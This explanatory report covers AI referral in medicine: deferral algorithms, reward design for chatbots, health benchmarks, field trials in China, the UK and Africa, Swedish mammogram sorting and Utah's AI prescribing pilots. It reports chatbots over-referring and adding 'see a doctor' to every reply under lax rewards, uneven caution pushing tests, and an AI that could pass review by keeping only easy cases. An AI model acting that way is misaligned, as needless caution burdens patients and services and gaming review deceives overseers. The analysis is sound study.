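Wu and colleagues tested their policy using an image classifier and one real person's labels for noisy photographs. The policy's error rate was 1.26 to 4.21 percentage points lower than when images were assigned at random to the person or the classifier in the same proportions. Random assignment is an easy standard to beat, and the system received the correct answer after every decision, which seldom happens in medicine.

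Each referral uses up some of the expert's attention. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated experts whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls with every case they handle. Their system learns not to refer a case when the expert's help would be more useful on later ones. They scored it by its average accuracy across all possible divisions of work between the human and the AI. On a set of photographs, it scored 74.0, compared with 71.0 for the next best method. When the experts tired quickly, it scored 71.7, compared with 67.5.

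Zhang and colleagues also tested their system with a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, and it again did best. They applied the curve to simulated readers of bowel tissue slides, so the test shows that the system copes with a realistic decline in performance, but not that it works with real readers. The simulation also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that no reader recovers until the next session.

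Mou and colleagues allow the expert's skill to change in any pattern, such as improving after lunch. Their system uses the time and whether the expert was right on recent cases. With a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over a working week, it raised the area under the ROC curve for chest X-rays from 0.792 to 0.837, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had exaggerated the changes in skill to make differences between methods easier to see, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller.

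They also replayed the answers that three real people had given when labelling photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points for one person (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.0) and by 1.8 for another. The third person's gain of 0.8 could have been due to chance. These gains are close to those with simulated versions of the same people, which is some reassurance that the simulations were realistic.

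A system like this can measure an expert's accuracy only from the cases it refers to them. If it stops referring cases to a tired radiologist, it can't detect when the radiologist has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest referring an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the accuracy records to monitor staff.

No working clinician received a case from the system in any of these five experiments. There is good evidence that such methods can exploit differences between experts when those differences exist and the system can measure them. There is little evidence about how doctors would respond to being sent only the cases that are difficult for an AI.

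Pugnana and colleagues question whether a system should choose between the human and the AI at all. In their example, there are four possible answers. The AI and the human each see a different fact that narrows the four to two. Each is right half of the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%, but the two facts together always identify the answer. Pugnana and colleagues therefore train a second model that uses the human's input, and ask for that input only when it is expected to improve the prediction enough to justify using one of a limited number of questions.

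The person with the headache is in a similar position. The chatbot has information about the change in personality, and an optometrist can see whether the optic discs are swollen. Asking the optometrist for that one finding would combine the two pieces of information.

### What to reward a chatbot for

A general chatbot has no "defer" output. Developers train it partly by scoring its replies and reinforcing the ones that score well, so the scoring sets a referral threshold even if nobody chose one.

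Suppose a chatbot loses M points for failing to refer someone who needed it and N points for referring someone who didn't. It then scores best by referring whenever the probability that the person needs a referral is above N/(M + N). The threshold for doctors is derived in the same way.

| Penalty for a missed referral | Penalty for a needless referral | Best policy for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
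| 1 | 0 | Refer everyone who has any risk |
| 0 | 1 | Refer nobody |
| 1 | 1 | Refer above a 50% risk |
| 32 | 1 | Refer above a 3% risk |

Training has to penalise both missed cases and needless referrals, because with only the first penalty the chatbot learns to refer everyone, and with only the second it learns never to refer. If the two penalties are equal, it learns to refer only when cancer is more likely than not, so it would reassure people with a 40% risk.

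With the last pair of penalties, referring 100 people at a 3% risk loses 97 points on average, and referring none loses 96, so the chatbot's score is almost the same either way, as it should be at the threshold. But a few unlucky cases can skew the training, so the chatbot needs many examples.

The mix of training examples also matters. Even with the right penalties, a chatbot may learn to treat headaches in general as dangerous if almost a third of the headaches it trains on are emergencies.

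Developers' guidelines cover both kinds of error in words but don't give a ratio between them. One principle in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, is to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, likewise said that ChatGPT can help people understand medical topics but was never meant to replace expert advice, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

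An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had a rule called "Provide information without giving regulated advice". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists it among the developer-level rules. In OpenAI's example, as summarised by phosseini, a user feels dizzy, and the model should mention possible causes such as dehydration or low blood pressure, avoid a diagnosis, and encourage the user to consult a professional. A chatbot that generalised from this example would give the same advice to a user who felt dizzy after standing up too quickly and to one who had also lost the use of an arm.

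Anthropic is more explicit about the downsides of caution. In its constitution for Claude, its AI model, it writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that being overly cautious is as real a risk as being harmful. On that view, N can't be zero. This principle is too general to settle whether Claude should send a dizzy user to a doctor, but the constitution leaves room for Anthropic to add more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice.

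Anthropic uses a separate small model to scan conversations on Claude.ai for possible risk of suicide or self-harm. When it detects a possible risk, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Because the detector is separate, a developer can adjust its threshold without changing how the chatbot talks about everything else. However, the chatbot's reply may not fit the banner, so a user could see a helpline number beside a reply that treats the problem as minor.

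Health benchmarks come closer to giving a ratio, because they assign points. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench, for which 262 doctors wrote 48,562 scoring criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Meeting a criterion can add or subtract points. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese alternative, notes that HealthBench adds up these points without requiring any minimum. A reply that fails to send someone to hospital could therefore make up the lost points with a clear explanation and good advice about rest.

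*ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of its 30 criteria, but a reply could still pass without making a needed referral if it met enough of the other criteria. A safer rule would fail any reply that misses an emergency, and limit needless emergency referrals across the whole test so that models aren't rewarded for sending everyone to emergency care.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench's weights because people set them by hand without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. For referral, this means nobody has explained how many needless referrals should count as much as one missed referral.

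HealthBench includes cases in which an emergency referral would be wrong. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) analyses HealthBench's 482 conversations about emergency referral. In 453 of them, most of the doctors agreed on one category: 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 depended on facts the user hadn't given. A chatbot that sent everyone to an emergency department would be right in 31% of the 453. The analysis also reports how often each model gives emergency advice to people in the other two groups, so needless urgency counts against the model.

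For the 180 uncertain conversations, HealthBench accepts a reply that either asks for the missing facts or explains which symptoms would make the problem an emergency. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, is stricter about conditional advice. When a patient needs to be seen in person, it counts "if it doesn't get better, then go" as no referral. It also grades the referral's urgency and hospital department, and has a separate category for replies that only tell the patient to see a doctor.

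These two standards are compatible. A condition the user can already check, such as a sudden onset, lets them decide at once whether to see a doctor, whereas "see a doctor if it doesn't improve" puts off the decision and can be added to any reply. A scoring system that gave both the same credit would teach a chatbot to add the second to every reply.

When developers train a chatbot on a benchmark, flaws in the scoring affect how the chatbot behaves. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses 29 general criteria as rewards for training health chatbots. If such criteria reward advice to follow up with a clinician but don't penalise needless advice, a chatbot earns more reward by adding that advice to every reply. The models that advised 95% of patients and caregivers to consult a professional behaved as one would expect under such a reward, though the rewards their developers used aren't public.

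A better reward would score whether to refer, how soon and to whom separately, so that a chatbot couldn't get the full reward just by saying "see a doctor". It would penalize a needless referral to an emergency department more than a needless referral to a pharmacist. It would also score the whole conversation instead of one reply, because a chatbot that is penalized for not answering immediately will learn not to ask clarifying questions, such as whether a headache came on suddenly.

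## Field trials and working deployments

A chatbot's training affects care only if patients and doctors act on what it tells them. Chen and colleagues measured whether they do in June 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. For each online booking with one of 117 doctors, the researchers randomly decided whether to send the patient a link to a chatbot, on average a day before the visit. They sent no links to patients of another 62 doctors. They registered the experiment in advance, and their main comparison covers 11,666 visits to the 117 doctors.

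On average, doctors prescribed medicine at 87% of these visits and ordered a test at 23%. Access to the chatbot changed both:

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |
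| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7 points |

The effects of using the chatbot are much larger than the effects of being offered it, because only 17% of the patients who were offered it used it. Younger people, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it, so other patients might react differently.

Total spending did not change significantly. The average medicine bill fell by about 7 yuan and the average test bill rose by about 6 yuan, though the second figure is imprecise. Spending less on medicine doesn't shorten the wait for a scan, however. The hospital has about 900 outpatient visits a day, so offering the chatbot before all of them would lead to about 24 more visits with a test each day. If every patient used it and reacted as the volunteers did, there would be about 145 more.

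### Why testing rose

Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the chatbot's uneven caution about drugs and tests, which they trace to developers' fear of lawsuits. They say patients took the chatbot's advice to their doctors.

The conversations support this account. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, but the chatbot brought them up in 58.2% of its replies. The rise in testing also came mainly from doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. There was little or no rise among doctors who insist on their own authority, though one would expect a rise in that group if doctors were ordering tests to protect themselves from better-informed patients.

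Chen and colleagues also sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. Each model recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of its replies that discussed tests. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that it would not vary so much if the models were simply reflecting medical evidence.

That is good evidence that developers' choices affect the advice, but weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits explains those choices. The experiment compared a cautious chatbot with no chatbot. A chatbot that was equally frank about drugs and tests might also have reduced antibiotic prescribing, by telling patients that antibiotics don't cure colds. To isolate the effect of the caution, researchers would have to give some patients a cautious chatbot and others a more neutral one.

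Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the prescriptions no longer written were probably unnecessary, but others may have been useful. The extra tests may have found disease early or wasted money. Fewer patients came back within two weeks, perhaps because they had recovered, gone elsewhere or seen less need for follow-up. Three to six months later, the fall in prescribing had disappeared, but visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though this difference was only marginally significant.

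The caution about welfare is justified, because the records show which tests doctors ordered but not which ones patients needed. The trial does establish that a chatbot can lower the threshold for testing across a hospital without anyone there deciding to lower it.

### Whether people follow the advice

In the Chinese trial, attendance was about the same with and without access to the chatbot, so the chatbot did not noticeably discourage people from attending. The trial can't show whether a chatbot persuades people to seek care, because everyone in it had already booked an appointment.

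Patients offered the chatbot may have trusted the doctor less. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of them intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of the other patients. But only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records show no difference between the groups in how many bought their medicine or completed their tests.

Evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of users followed personal advice from a chatbot, even when the stakes were high. By contrast, about half of the people whom an American COVID-19 tool directed to emergency care did not go.

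People can follow the right advice only if they first get it from the conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each person read a description of an illness, imagined having it, chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups talked to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used their normal sources at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

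| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of the models' knowledge never reached people's final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

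People then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. A model typically suggested about two possible conditions, and only 34% of its suggestions were right. Of the conditions people named in their final answers, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that typically causes a sudden, severe headache. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

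Better conversations would have improved the choice of care level less than the diagnosis, because the models chose the wrong level 44% of the time even with the full description. The models were from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. That should raise the figures in the first row of the table, but it will raise those in the second only if the model also asks for the facts it needs and gives an answer people can use. Most people would probably find one clear recommendation about where to go, and how soon, more useful than a list of possible diseases.

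The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or be too frightened to describe it well. But real people were a much harder test than simulated ones. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patient chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level or none did. A developer who tested a triage chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore badly overestimate how well it would work.

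Bean and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to make their models refer too readily, which could overwhelm health services. They found no significant sign of this in their trial, where participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, whether or not they used a model. But many newer chatbots advise nearly everyone to see a professional, so the result may not hold for them.

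### Advice to health workers

Medical training doesn't guarantee that someone will use an AI's advice well. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient, got feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic saw the same patient and rated the plans without knowing which had been revised.

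The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who later read a selection of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. One reason may be that the health workers were only slightly more likely to follow the model's advice when it matched the doctor's judgment than when it didn't.

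The disagreement between the two sets of reviewers matters for anyone who tests an AI on written records, because a plan can look more thorough on paper without suiting the patient any better. The clinic doctors' judgement deserves more weight because they could examine the patient, though the academics may have been better placed to assess the management of long-term risks.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit in African primary care. In 118 consultations (8%), clinicians removed a risk to the patient by changing their notes after advice from a model. But they also adopted some of the model's harmful suggestions. Clinician review makes an AI's advice safer only if the clinician can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

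None of these studies directly compares referral decisions. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to do so in Rwanda, where community health workers with limited clinical training decide whether to treat a patient or send them to a health centre. The researchers would record 800 consultations, give translated transcripts to GPT-4, and ask panels of three Rwandan GPs whether the health worker and the model had each made the right decision. They expected results in late 2025 but do not appear to have published any.

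The design avoids two weaknesses of most referral audits. It includes patients the health worker did not refer, and the GPs judge each case from the consultation alone before they see what happened over the next two weeks.

GPT-4 could not ask any questions of its own, so it would have to rely on the answers to the health worker's questions. The study also excludes emergencies, where a missed referral does the most harm. And because it compares the health worker with the model alone, it would not show that health workers using the model would refer better, even if the model clearly did better than the health worker. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used a model did much worse than the model did by itself.

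Simpler software can also change how many people health workers refer. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* describes a digital screening tool in Rwanda. When health workers used it, referrals to health facilities fell by 24.2%, and in one district the referral rate dropped from 79.8% to 32.5%. This would free a lot of capacity if the patients who stayed in the community were safe there, but referral counts don't measure safety.

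### Sorting mammograms

The best evidence that AI can decide how much human attention a case gets comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other, software first gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

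| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The later cancers are those doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening, or within two years of her last one. They count as missed cases in the detection rate. That rate rose without an increase in false alarms, which affected about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer in each group.

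Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% fall in radiologists' reading work, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. If work means the number of readings, scans had an average of 1.12 readers instead of two, so about one scan in eight got a second reader.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the rise in detection suggests. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or not at all, and some may never have caused harm. But the expert panel reports that most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which are the cancers screening is meant to find. The trial's main aim was to check that using fewer readings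 did not cause more cancers to be missed, and its results rule out an increase of more than 18% in cancers appearing between screenings.

The trial also cannot show how much of the improvement came from sorting. The software helped radiologists find cancers as well, and that help alone could explain the higher detection rate. The reduction in work, however, comes directly from giving most scans only one reader.

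In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every scan, and results from Norway show why that matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports how the version of the software used in the trial scored cancers that Norwegian screening had already found. It gave 87.1% of them the top score, so radiologists who read only the scans with that score would have missed nearly 13% of these cancers. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, but the same rule would still have missed about one in fifteen.

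Several features of screening made this kind of sorting possible. The software looks for one disease in one kind of image. Later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that screening missed, so researchers can measure under-referral as well as over-referral. Referred cases go to radiologists who already work for the screening programme. The second reading happens without the woman having to understand the software's score, decide whether to trust it, or book anything.

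A chatbot that advises someone about a headache has none of these advantages. The Swedish trial is therefore good evidence for AI that sorts cases inside a service, but it provides little evidence about AI that advises people at home.

Even a narrow system needs local checks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google ran its mammography software at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The scans differed enough from those in earlier tests that the developers had to recalibrate the software's threshold. If they had switched it on immediately, it could have sent too many or too few cases to a second reader.

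### Loosening review in Utah

A health service can also start with a human checking everything and reduce the checks as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI from the company Doctronic, which the state allowed in 2026 to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. According to TechTarget, the AI may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription.

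In October, Utah went further and approved an AI from Nolla Health that can start a prescription for acne from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review: a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah also added pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

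In the first stage, the AI refers every case, which lets people measure how often it is wrong before anyone relies on it. The formula for a single case leaves out this benefit. Referring every case would still be a poor permanent policy for an AI that is usually right.

How much a developer can learn this way depends on how rare the errors are. The table assumes that each patient has one prescription and that the doctor notices every serious error:

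| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A clean record after 500 patients is strong evidence against an error rate of 1 in 100, but not against one of 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but not for drugs that can be fatal at the wrong dose. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an AI that served 100,000 patients could seriously harm 100 of them.

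The later samples can find rarer errors, but slowly. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of which is dangerous, and doctors check a random 10%. On average, they would find one dangerous prescription every ten weeks and miss the other nine. Checking all the highest-risk prescriptions, plus a random sample of the rest, would catch more of them for the same amount of work.

How strict a review rule is also depends on what it counts. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors check Doctronic's AI in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a check of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. The second rule is much stricter. Under the first,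 if each patient renewed one drug, there would be little more than one renewal per drug on average, so the AI could finish the real-time stage without having renewed some drugs at all.

The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI's decisions generally matched doctors' judgement in the first five months. The sample was small, and the doctors worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in moving to the next stage. The state has begun an independent review.

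A review of prescriptions can reveal patients whom the AI treated but should have referred, but not patients whom it referred needlessly. An AI that kept only the easiest cases would therefore pass every stage while saving doctors little work. To detect this, reviewers would need to check a sample of the patients the AI referred.

Responsibility for errors becomes more important as the checks loosen, because no doctor approves most of the prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months of relief from certain rules and states that the relief is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek a remedy under any law the agreement doesn't waive. The health law scholar Michelle Mello found Doctronic's contract less clear about who is accountable if its AI injures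 someone.
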